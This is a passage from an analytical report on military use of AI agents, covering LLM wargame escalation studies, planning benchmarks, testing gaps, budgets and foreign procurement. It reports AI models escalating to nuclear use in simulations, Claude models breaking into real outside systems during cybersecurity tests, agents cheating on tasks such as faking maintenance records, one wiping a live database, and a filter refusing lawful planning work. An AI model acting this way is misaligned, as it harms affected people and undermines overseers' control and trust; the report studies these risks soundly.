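|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A strike on a purely civilian target breaks the principle of distinction, which requires armies to aim only at military targets. A strike on a dual-use target can be lawful if the military gain justifies the expected harm. Drinkall also estimated the civilian casualties from each type of strike, using three real attacks of that type. The average estimate rose from 16.5 casualties per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped early would have missed the worst behavior.

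Six countries can take up to 252 actions in one simulation. Even Llama's civilian strikes were only about 1.4 percent of that maximum, but a single deliberate strike on a hospital could be a war crime.

Drinkall acknowledged that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. No human players took the same test, so it is unclear whether officers would have done better. The three models were also several generations old by the end of 2026.

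### Nuclear threats in games and in multiple-choice questions

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

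In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model ever chose to give in or withdraw. Deadlines changed behavior sharply. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other two models, usually because it held back. In games with a time limit, it escalated much further and won 75 percent of the time, so testing it only in open-ended games would have made it seem cautious.

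Some of the escalation came from the game's design. To imitate accidents, Payne's program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and this happened at least once in 86 percent of games. These replacements caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and in both GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of force. The prompts also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and some warned that an opportunity might not come again.

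*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI, used a more tightly controlled method. It tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios with multiple-choice answers. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the crisis scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

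Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers but threatened it in 8 to 22 percent. The answers were also unstable. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 percent a model switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options across runs. The team used a setting that allows random variation. A stricter setting would probably have made the answers more alike, but it would not have made them better. Gemini, the most consistent model in crises, also chose nuclear use most often.

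Much of the gap between nuclear use in 95 percent of games and in under 2 percent of answers arises because one study counted whole games and the other counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2 percent of its decisions, each independent of the others, about 47 percent of games of that length would include at least one use. The opponent, the deadlines and the accidents probably explain most of the remaining gap.

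The models' choices also varied with details of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Part of this difference may be realistic, since nuclear states have different doctrines. Differences due to language are harder to justify. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

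### From a simulation to a headquarters

A simulation can show that a model is capable of a bad choice and what makes that choice more likely, but not how often the model would make it in a real headquarters. A staff agent works under a commander's orders and alongside lawyers, and nobody gives it a list of options that includes bombing a refugee camp. The military version of the model may also have different training and instructions. But a real enemy would try to deceive the agent, and Drinkall's simulations did not include such deception.

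The experiments are therefore most useful for deciding what to test. Before an agent helps with a campaign plan, testers could repeat each request several times, add a deadline, and run the exercise long enough for the agent's behavior to drift. Each of these changed the results for public models, and testers could try them all on a military version in a few days.

### The test behind Thunderforge's 36 percent

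The best-known claim that agents help military planners comes from Thunderforge, a planning system. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI the contract for it in March 2025 without disclosing the value, Defense One (2025) reported. Anduril and Microsoft are partners, and the first users are the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the system drafts operations plans and orders, runs automated wargames of possible courses of action, and compares their risks. Scale AI said that its agents would work "always under human oversight".

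The Pacific command has used the project's work in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its staff plans against a simulated enemy. Just before the second half of one exercise, command official Bob Stephenson said it was the first time the staff had used online AI tools, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*.

In October 2026, a Breaking Defense item reported that planning teams had finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work as good as or better than that of control groups. In mission analysis, a staff studies its orders, the enemy and its own forces to define the problem before anyone proposes a plan. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized the item, attributed the result to "independent testing by a leading defense research organization".

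The same item described an e-book from the vendor, Scale AI, on planning with agents. Scale AI also sponsored a download page for the e-book on Defense One's site, with the 36 percent figure in the page's headline. Neither the summary nor the download page includes the research organization's name, the number of teams that took part or the method used to judge quality. The original evaluation does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

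Scale AI's claims also go beyond the reported test, which covered only mission analysis. Its *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36 percent. If mission analysis took a third of all planning time, making it 36 percent shorter would save only 12 percent overall. In a paper about Europe's defense, Scale AI called AI agents "already proven" in American pilot systems for command and control. A single test of one step would not establish that, even if it went exactly as described.

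A saving of this size is plausible, because mission analysis involves a lot of reading and models process text quickly. The control groups also make this better evidence than most official claims. One such claim came from Emil Michael, who said in June that AI could cut the work on a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, pointed out that it was still unclear whether the work was any good. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, reported in November that some early results in the armed services had not lived up to the hype.

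### What models leave out of a mission analysis

Scale AI's *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests the same planning step in much more detail. It gave 20 models the documents for ten invented crises and asked for a mission analysis of each. Another model graded the resulting briefs against 1,257 specific requirements written by military planning experts.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Briefs from the main group of 16 models met 58 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, but only 33 percent when the planner had to infer it. The briefs were especially weak on the decisions a commander would soon have to make and the information needed to make them.

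About 60 percent of the failures were omissions. In one case, a document listed seven partner governments by name, but the model's brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". The phrase isn't false, so a busy reader would probably accept it. A planner would have to go back to the documents to learn which countries might provide airfields.

Each brief also contained, on average, three to five of the mistakes that the experts had identified in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The count is approximate because the four planners who checked the grading often disagreed about these items.

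In another nine cases, a content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence without explanation. This supports Michael's worry that a model may refuse lawful military work. But a planner would at least notice a brief that stopped mid-sentence, unlike one that was missing the list of partners.

These results do not contradict the 36 percent claim. The researchers tested models alone, with one prompt and a 3,000-word limit, while the Thunderforge test was of teams using the system, whose members could fill gaps. Human staffs also miss things, and the benchmark has no human-written briefs for comparison. Scale AI has a commercial reason to show that a model alone is not enough, since it sells systems built around models. But it released the documents, briefs and grades, so other researchers can check its work, which they can't do with the Thunderforge test.

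Planners can also divide the job among several agents. In an Army-style trial described by Small Wars Journal (2026), one agent analyzed the enemy and terrain, while another combined the first agent's work with a general analysis to write the mission statement and timeline. This gives each agent a smaller task, but if the first agent leaves out an enemy unit, the second may build a timeline that ignores it.

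### Break-ins and cheating during tests

Agents can also do things nobody wanted. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

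*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

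People made the configuration error in Anthropic's tests, but the models' response to it matters for armed forces because they rehearse with software that resembles what they use in war. If someone connected an agent to the live supply system during an exercise, the agent could treat the system as simulated, cancel fuel deliveries to test a plan, and leave real units short. Army Cyber Command's sandbox also depends on keeping practice separate from real operations. A classified network would keep such an agent off the public internet, but the agent could still damage other systems on that network.

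A less noticeable problem is cheating, when an agent makes a task look complete by breaking the rules instead of doing the work. For example, an agent that has to find 40 vehicles fit to travel might find 37 and change the maintenance records of three others so they appear fit. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a security startup, published the results of its own tests across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

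| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have all agreed to supply models for classified networks. Google's two models are nearly at opposite ends of the table, so knowing which company made a model is not enough to predict how much it will cheat. An office that replaces one Gemini model with another could get far more cheating or far less, and the Pentagon's 30-day target leaves little time to find out which.

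These rates probably overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because testers looking for cheating choose situations that allow it. The versions on military networks may also differ from the public ones. Extra training could make the military versions more careful, but training them to refuse less could also weaken other restraints. Officials can learn which has happened only by testing those versions.

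### Whether some tasks are mathematically out of reach

Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argues in *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) that some of the agents' limits are mathematical. Defense One cited his argument in its report on Agent Network, the system that searches intelligence feeds and offers commanders options.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a text of a given length, it does the same amount of computation to choose each new token, however hard the question is. For a text of *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, the amount of computation grows roughly as *N*² × *d*. The Sikkas measured about 109 billion operations in one small model for any 17-token input, whether it was a request for an explanation or a math problem.

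Some tasks need more steps than this. The time-hierarchy theorem, from 1965, proves that computers can solve some problems only when given more time. The Sikkas conclude that a model can complete tasks above its limit only by luck. They add that a second agent often can't check the first, because checking may need just as much computation. Their example is proving that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing it with every alternative means examining about 61 quadrillion routes.

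One reply is that a model can write thousands of intermediate steps before it answers, and each step adds computation. Sikka and Sikka answer that every step has the same limit and that the number of steps allowed is far too small for many hard tasks. They are right about tasks whose difficulty grows exponentially, if the model has to do all the work itself.

An agent doesn't have to check all 61 quadrillion routes through 20 cities, because it can write and run a program that uses a faster method. One from 1962 finds the shortest route in roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can finish in seconds. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that systems combining models with other software, or several models together, can do more than a single model can.

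Their theorem also seems too broad as written. It covers any task that takes *n*³ steps or more, where *n* is smaller than *N*. But if *n* is also no larger than *d*, which is often several thousand, then *n*³ is less than *N*² × *d*, and the task may fit within the limit.

The argument is therefore a good reason not to let a model work out a complicated schedule without running a program, but it does not show that agents are unable to plan. A logistics officer moving forty vehicles needs a route that avoids weak bridges and leaves enough fuel, and a simple program can check both. The route rarely has to be provably optimal. The practical danger is that the agent guesses instead of running the program, or gives the program the wrong weight limit for a bridge.

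Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that agents had done weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. But he also mentioned a company whose agent had wiped a live database, and said the real danger was a confident agent running with no log and no person responsible for it.

### Who tests military agents

The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 do not cover staff agents. Toh and Ayoub reported that, with the Pentagon's main testing office cut in half, suppliers have taken on some of the testing.

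According to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Taps Scale AI for Thunderforge Program to Accelerate DOD-Wide AI Use*, Scale AI's contract covers testing and evaluation as well as the agents. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company had already helped the Pentagon build benchmark tests for language models. Its staff also worked on the nuclear benchmark and MA-Bench. The government needs the company's expertise, and the two benchmarks include results unfavorable to the models. But an official assessing whether Thunderforge works would rely heavily on a firm that profits if it does. Scale AI itself has called for a "robust third-party testing and evaluation capacity".

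Independent testing would take time. If an agent completes 300 varied tasks without a serious failure, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate on such tasks is below 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tasks without a serious failure. Software can check some parts of the agent's plans, such as whether a convoy has enough fuel, but experts would have to read the plans. The tester would have to repeat much of this work for each new model.

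Army Cyber Command's supervised trials are closer to sound practice, because people watch each agent before they loosen its limits. But the command has not published failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how well an agent must perform before it gets more freedom.

### A person who has seconds to decide

The last safeguard is the commander who approves or rejects what the agents propose. The Pentagon says Agent Network will present options "within seconds". A commander may take longer to decide, but if speed is the reason for buying the system, commanders will be under pressure to decide quickly too.

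Scale AI argues that commanders should move from "in the loop", where they review every piece of data by hand, to "on the loop", where they set goals and direct the system. It calls manual review a "fatal bottleneck". The argument has some merit, since no general reads every intelligence report and commanders already act on summaries from their staff.

A commander can question a staff officer, learn over months where that officer's judgment is weak, and hold the officer responsible for a mistake. An agent's weaknesses are harder to learn, because it may give a different answer when asked the same question again, and the supplier may replace its model every few weeks. In a white paper, Scale AI wrote that today's AI has performed at best "like a clever junior staffer". If that comparison is right, commanders need to check an agent's work before they send troops somewhere based on it.

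A quick review can catch some mistakes. For example, a commander who knows that friendly troops are in a village will reject an option to shell it. Omissions were the most common failure in MA-Bench, and they are much harder to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong. To find one, the reviewer has to go back to the source documents. At ordinary reading speed, each document set in MA-Bench would take from about 25 minutes to nearly three hours to read.

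Automation bias makes this worse. People check an agent less carefully the more often it is right, so they may be more likely to miss the mistakes it still makes.

A reviewer who approves a recommendation within seconds can catch an error only if they already know enough to spot it. For other decisions, a command could have the agents solve the problem several times and show where the answers differ, along with the options they discarded. It could also include flawed options in exercises and count how many its officers reject. If the officers approved most of them, the commander's signature would add little protection.

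## How large military demand is, in money and across countries

A developer that doubts its agents are ready for military work can more easily refuse a small customer. By the published figures, the Pentagon is a very small customer for general models, and it wants to spend far more on drones. It still has power over developers, mostly because the government can damage their other business. China and France are also buying general models for their militaries, but most of the public evidence of demand for agents comes from the United States.

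### Contract money against company revenue

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Its 2025 Pentagon award is worth at most $200 million. Spread over two years, that is $100 million a year, or about 0.2 percent of revenue.

The commitments are much smaller. Public records show $1,999,999 under that award by March 2026 and $3.5 million from Cyber Command. OpenAI earns the two amounts combined in less than an hour at its late-2026 rate.

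The biggest expansions of 2026 don't seem to have brought larger published awards. OpenAI moved onto classified networks through an amendment to its 2025 agreement. Knowledge Hub Media's *The Pentagon's New AI Deal with Google*, a weak secondhand source, describes Google's classified deal of April 2026 as an amendment too. eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google's Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* also traces GenAI.mil to Google's 2025 award. If so, the $1,999,998 that the Pentagon committed to Google at signing comes to about $1.25 for each of the 1.6 million people who had used the portal by June. Either later payments are missing from the public record or Google is charging very little.

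Very low prices would not be unusual. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that each federal agency could have ChatGPT for $1. Six days later it offered Claude to all three branches of government, also for $1, and in September it priced Grok at 42 cents per agency. The developers probably wanted federal workers to get used to their products before trying to make money from them. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with GSA, under which agencies pay by use, fits that explanation.

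Court filings by Anthropic suggest that the contract records miss most of the military's business with developers. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, expected the Pentagon's ban to cost the company more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. That is 75 times the commitment recorded for Anthropic's own agreement. However, some of this revenue was only expected, and some presumably came through Palantir, whose payments to Anthropic would not be recorded as Pentagon contracts with Anthropic. Anthropic also had a legal reason to make its losses look large.

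Even so, $150 million was about 0.8 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the time, based on the annual rate of $19 billion reported in BingX's *Anthropic annual revenue races past $19 billion*. The share could have grown. Ramasamy said recurring revenue from all public-sector customers had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026.

The money committed under federal AI contracts is also rising quickly, but the contracts' maximum value is rising faster. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that commitments grew from $261 million in 2022 to $675 million in 2024 and $7.2 billion in its 2026 count. The maximum value grew from $355 million to $4.6 billion and then $91.8 billion. The committed share therefore fell from 74 percent in 2022 to 8 percent in 2026. These figures include civilian agencies and every kind of AI, so they don't measure military spending on general models.

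Chatbots alone will probably never make the Pentagon a major customer. If it paid $20 a month for each of 3 million people, the bill would be $720 million a year, or 1.4 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and several developers would share it. Agents could change this because they use much more computing. If 100,000 staff each ran agents that cost $100 per working day, the bill would be about $2.5 billion a year, or 5 percent of OpenAI's revenue. These prices and user numbers are assumptions, but the possibility of such growth could give a developer a reason to accept low prices now.

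### What the $54.6 billion covers

A request of $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027 is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) describes the group as the replacement for Replicator, an earlier drone program. Some news reports cite the request as if it paid for AI in general. The Next Web, for example, used it to show that spending on AI matched the growth of GenAI.mil.

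The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) itemizes $53.6 billion under the heading "Drone Dominance". This is almost certainly most of the same money, and the other $1 billion is presumably in the regular budget.

| Part of "Drone Dominance" | Request | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | $16.85 billion | Uncrewed systems for air, sea and land |
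| Defense against drones | $14.40 billion | Interceptors and other protection, extended to more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | $13.53 billion | Leased supply sites, container platforms, transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.50 billion | Software and interfaces that let uncrewed systems work together |
| Force generation | $4.32 billion | Operators, planners, exercises, upkeep |

Nothing in this list is for staff agents. The $54.6 billion figure is much too high even as a measure of narrow weapon autonomy, because only the collaborative autonomy line, about 8 percent of the itemized total, is mainly for software. The rest mostly pays for equipment, supply and people.

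The same budget overview has three lines for AI. The smallest, an additional $500 million, is the closest to general agents and is less than 1 percent of the drone request. It would go to the lead projects of Hegseth's January strategy, which include Enterprise Agents and Agent Network. The overview says this money would automate work in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. Another $2.4 billion is for "AI-enabled deterrence", and the details are classified.

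By far the largest AI item in the budget is $46 billion for computing infrastructure. It would pay for shared, government-owned systems to replace scattered clusters of AI chips, including regional centers near the combatant commands and small units in shipping containers. These systems could run staff agents or train image-recognition software for drones. The budget does not divide the money between such uses, so only an unknown share of the $46 billion should count as demand for general models.

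All these figures are requests, and most of the drone money depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In September 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) was still describing House proposals and disputes over the year's weapons funding. Money from earlier budgets gives a less dramatic but more reliable comparison. The $225.9 million that the drone group received in fiscal 2026 is about 28 times the $8 million that the Pentagon committed to the four developers when it signed their awards.

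Spending is also a poor measure of how widely the military uses a technology. Each drone has to be built and shipped, then replaced if it crashes, while a developer can give another thousand people access to a model at little cost. The Pentagon could use general-purpose models in most of its offices and still spend many times more on drones.

### What gives a small customer influence

By Anthropic's estimates, the Pentagon can cost a developer far more than it pays. The company expected to lose a little over $150 million a year from Pentagon contracts but feared losing several billion dollars in 2026 as contractors and other customers stayed away. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would also have forced a vital chip supplier to stop selling to Anthropic. Axios added that venture capitalists had long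 avoided startups with close government ties because they considered politics and purchasing too unpredictable.

The government's lawyers later took a much narrower position, but the threat remained. Anthropic warned in its prospectus for a stock market listing that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus includes the Pentagon among its risk factors, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

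Yet Anthropic did not give in. If reports cited by Warren are right, Pentagon officials also hoped the May agreements with other companies would push Anthropic to drop its limits. By September, Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, so by then the Pentagon was replacing Anthropic rather than trying to change its mind. A weaker company might have signed, but Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled in the months before the ban, and it could survive without a customer that provided 1 percent of that revenue.

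In April 2026, more than 580 Google employees, including senior researchers at Google DeepMind, asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, The Next Web reported. They argued that Google could not monitor how the military used its models on networks cut off from the internet. Google agreed to the work anyway. The published contract money is unlikely to explain the decision, but Google's leaders may have wanted the government's goodwill, expected larger sales later or supported the work itself.

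Political and personal connections have also raised questions. Warren asked whether anyone at the Pentagon had talked with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives about choosing Reflection, the startup with no released model, though her letter does not claim that this happened. Jack Poulson, who publishes an investigative newsletter, raised a possible conflict of interest at OpenAI, which had recruited Paul Nakasone, a former head of Cyber Command, before it won the $3.5 million Cyber Command agreement. OpenAI did not answer the newsletter's questions. The recruitment of Nakasone before the agreement is a fair reason to ask about a conflict, but it is weak evidence of favoritism.

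The Pentagon's influence on what developers build is harder to show. The 2025 prototypes became the basis of AI tools on the military's classified networks, according to The Intercept, so small commitments had large effects inside the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse requests, but no published example shows a developer changing a public model to suit the military.

The military products that officials have described look much like the commercial ones. In a press release quoted by Vincent, the Pentagon promised that ChatGPT Mil would offer "a familiar commercial experience" adapted to military needs. Michael said of GenAI.mil that the Pentagon was trying to catch up with "what's basic in the commercial world". He also defended using several suppliers, saying the leading model may change every month. By following the commercial market in this way, the Pentagon is mostly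 accepting what developers have built for other customers.

The $46 billion for computing, almost as much as OpenAI earns in a year, could make the Pentagon less dependent on any one AI developer. With its own large computing centers, the Pentagon could run and retrain open models, which anyone can download. It could also press developers to install their models on its machines, and OpenAI would then lose some of the control it gets from running its models in its own cloud. But Congress would have to provide the money first, and the Pentagon would need engineers who could do the work.

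So far, the Pentagon has most clearly influenced the terms of sale and the special versions it receives, rather than the general models everyone else uses.

### Chinese tenders that name DeepSeek

The best public evidence about China comes from requests for bids on a procurement website run by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese armed forces. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of requests from a six-month period for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so even a hundred such requests would be only about one in 45,000 of the roughly 4.5 million notices posted in six months. But most of those notices have nothing to do with AI, and the PLA can keep sensitive purchases off the site.

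Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, has defense contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi, or at least a few million dollars, but these are for AI hardware. DeepSeek may earn nothing from such deals, because anyone can download its main models for free. Contract money is therefore an even worse measure of demand in China than in the United States.

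Reuters found fewer tenders, about a dozen from PLA-affiliated organizations in 2025, according to Taiwan News. Reuters said it could not verify all the tenders seen by the Jamestown Foundation, the think tank that published Cheung and Lau's work (Taipei Times, 2025). Researchers at Georgetown University independently support the broader finding. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, they described three years of PLA requests, including some to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. They were arguing for limits on China's access to American chips, so they had a reason to stress military use, but the requests are public documents that others can check.

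It is often unclear what kind of system the PLA wanted. Some projects in the Reuters report were robot dogs that work in packs and drone swarms that track targets. These are examples of narrow weapon autonomy, even if their software includes a general model. Other uses sound more like a chatbot. For example, a senior aircraft designer at a state-owned company said his team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research.

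In a more ambitious plan reported by Cheung and Lau, Chinese military researchers put DeepSeek at the center of a system covering the whole chain from surveillance to command, with specialized parts added for each field. The system would resemble the Pentagon's Agent Network, but the plan appears in research papers, and nobody has shown that the PLA has built it.

Some of the technical claims behind the plan look unreliable. One paper describes DeepSeek as an eighth the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Cheung and Lau also relay a view that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small drones and that the "more compact" V3 suits them better, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the two full models are the same size.

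Other PLA researchers have doubts similar to those in Washington. They reported that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, that results were hard to reproduce on a poor network, and that tests had used too few cases. Some worried that an enemy could manipulate open-source code, or that opaque reasoning would make it hard to hold anyone responsible for a killing. The PLA is therefore also debating reliability, and the tenders do not show which side is prevailing.

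### France's agreement with Mistral

In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a French developer of general models. Leo Marchandon of Reuters reported that the armed forces and related bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, can use Mistral's models, software and services. Mistral said it would fine-tune models and run them on France's own infrastructure.

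The agreement lasts three years and covers general models, AI assistants and document tools, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. Like GenAI.mil, it is a broad purchase of general models. The assistants described are chatbots, and neither report mentions agents that carry out long jobs by themselves. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it doesn't show how much France has used or paid for.

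A month earlier, France's procurement agency had awarded Airbus a €50 million framework contract to put AI into weapon and information systems. SatNews' *Airbus Defence and Space Awarded €50 Million Framework to Integrate Sovereign AI* (2025) reported that the contract covers space, air and maritime systems. The ministry's AI agency, which also runs the Mistral agreement, has a leading role in it. France is therefore buying general models and AI for particular military systems separately, as the United States does, but wants both from European suppliers to depend less on foreign ones.

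### Whether demand for agents is only American

| Country | What its forces asked for or bought | Kind of system | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Frontier models, GenAI.mil, Agent Network, Army cyber agents | Chatbots and bounded tools, with some moves toward general agents | Strong on purchases; weaker on how long agents work alone |
| China | Tools based on DeepSeek and other general models | Chatbots and narrow systems; general agents in research papers | Good on requests; weak on delivery and use |
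| France | Mistral's models, assistants and document tools | General models used as chatbots and document tools | Good on the agreement; little on use |
| France | Airbus's AI for weapon and information systems | Probably mostly narrow | Good on the contract; little on the products |

Australia may be another early customer. Poulson reported that Anthropic had worked with Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023, before the company announced its first exceptions for government agencies. This is one journalist's report, it concerns an intelligence agency rather than the military, and the work may not have involved a purchase. Meta has also allowed Britain, Japan and other allies to use Llama, but permission to use a free model is even weaker evidence of demand. These cases do not show what Britain, Israel, Russia or India have bought.

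China and France, like the United States, want general models for their forces, and both prefer to get them from their own companies. Demand for agents is well documented only in the United States, probably partly because more information is public there. Pentagon officials advertise their agents and a US court case forced the release of contract papers, while China's armed forces publish little about what they do with a model after buying it.

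The difference may also be temporary, because any force that already runs a general model can turn it into an agent. The promise of faster decisions would appeal to Chinese and French commanders as much as to American ones. Other major armed forces will therefore probably want agents too, although the tenders and agreements published so far do not prove that they already do.

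## What military buying means for restricting general agents

A restriction on general agents will be harder to achieve if more armed forces come to want them. It would need the participation of the states that can build such agents, and armed forces that rely on the agents will seek exemptions or press their governments to stay out. Buying general agents makes armed forces rely on them, so if this argument holds, each large military purchase makes an effective restriction less likely.

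The argument in this form and the judgments about each step are original to this reference. The published proposals for international limits discussed below are mostly about halting the development of more capable AI, so they apply only indirectly to agents that armed forces already run.

### Which states a restriction needs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty under which a coalition of states would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI. The coalition would also try to keep outsiders from catching up, beginning with export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. It would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions to put pressure on them.

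Such pressure could work on a country that imports its chips and has no leading developer. It would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the best AI chips, and it would work slowly on China, which has its own developers and chip makers. If either country stayed out of a rule against building more capable systems, its developers could keep training new models while developers elsewhere stopped. The first step of the argument is therefore strong for this kind of rule.

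It is less clear for a rule about using agents. One country could ban unsupervised agents from its own market without other countries' agreement. But a worldwide rule on use would need many more states to join than a rule on building, because anyone can download a capable open model and add the tools and permissions that make it an agent. Running one agent also takes far fewer chips than training its model did, so chip controls would hardly affect use.

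### Exemptions for armed forces

Existing AI rules support the prediction that armed forces will get exemptions. In May 2026 the European Union ratified the Council of Europe's treaty on AI (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Article 3 of the treaty excludes matters relating to national defence. The EU's own AI Act also does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

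But governments settled both texts in 2024, before the Pentagon made its awards for agentic workflows. Armed forces got these exemptions without relying on general agents, so buying agents can't have caused the exemptions. If armed forces do come to rely on general agents, though, a government might refuse to give up an exemption that was once routine.

Nuclear arms control is the best evidence against the second step. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on nuclear missiles more heavily than any army relies on AI, yet in 1991 they signed START, which limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START perhaps the closest existing agreement to a limit on frontier AI, citing its detailed technical requirements and verification methods. Each side accepted limits because the other did too and both could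 check compliance. When Russia suspended its participation in a successor treaty, New START, in 2023, it accused the United States of not complying.

START also left both countries with enough weapons to deter an attack. By analogy, a military would probably more readily accept limits on what its agents may do than a ban on having them.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests learning from decades of controls on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, including how they separate permitted from prohibited uses of the same technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans chemical weapons but lets factories use many of the same chemicals under inspection. An agent restriction with a military exemption would do the reverse by binding insurers and hospitals, whose systems would be fairly easy to inspect, while exempting the military,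 which has the most secrecy and the most dangerous tasks.

How much a military exemption weakens a rule depends on what the rule restricts. If the rule limits only how people use agents, it can still cover civilian use. If it limits building them, an exemption could defeat almost the whole rule, because a developer allowed to build a general agent for the Pentagon would then have one it could sell to anyone. Exempting the military from a limit on building would therefore have nearly the same effect as non-participation.

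### Replacing Claude on classified networks

The best evidence on whether buying creates reliance comes from the Pentagon's removal of Claude. In February 2026, before the break with Anthropic, an official conceded that the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly, saying that "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

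ExecutiveGov reported that President Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it." But the military kept using Claude in the Iran campaign during the six-month phase-out. According to McNamee of the news outlet Capital Brief, two people told The Washington Post that the military would keep using it until a replacement was ready.

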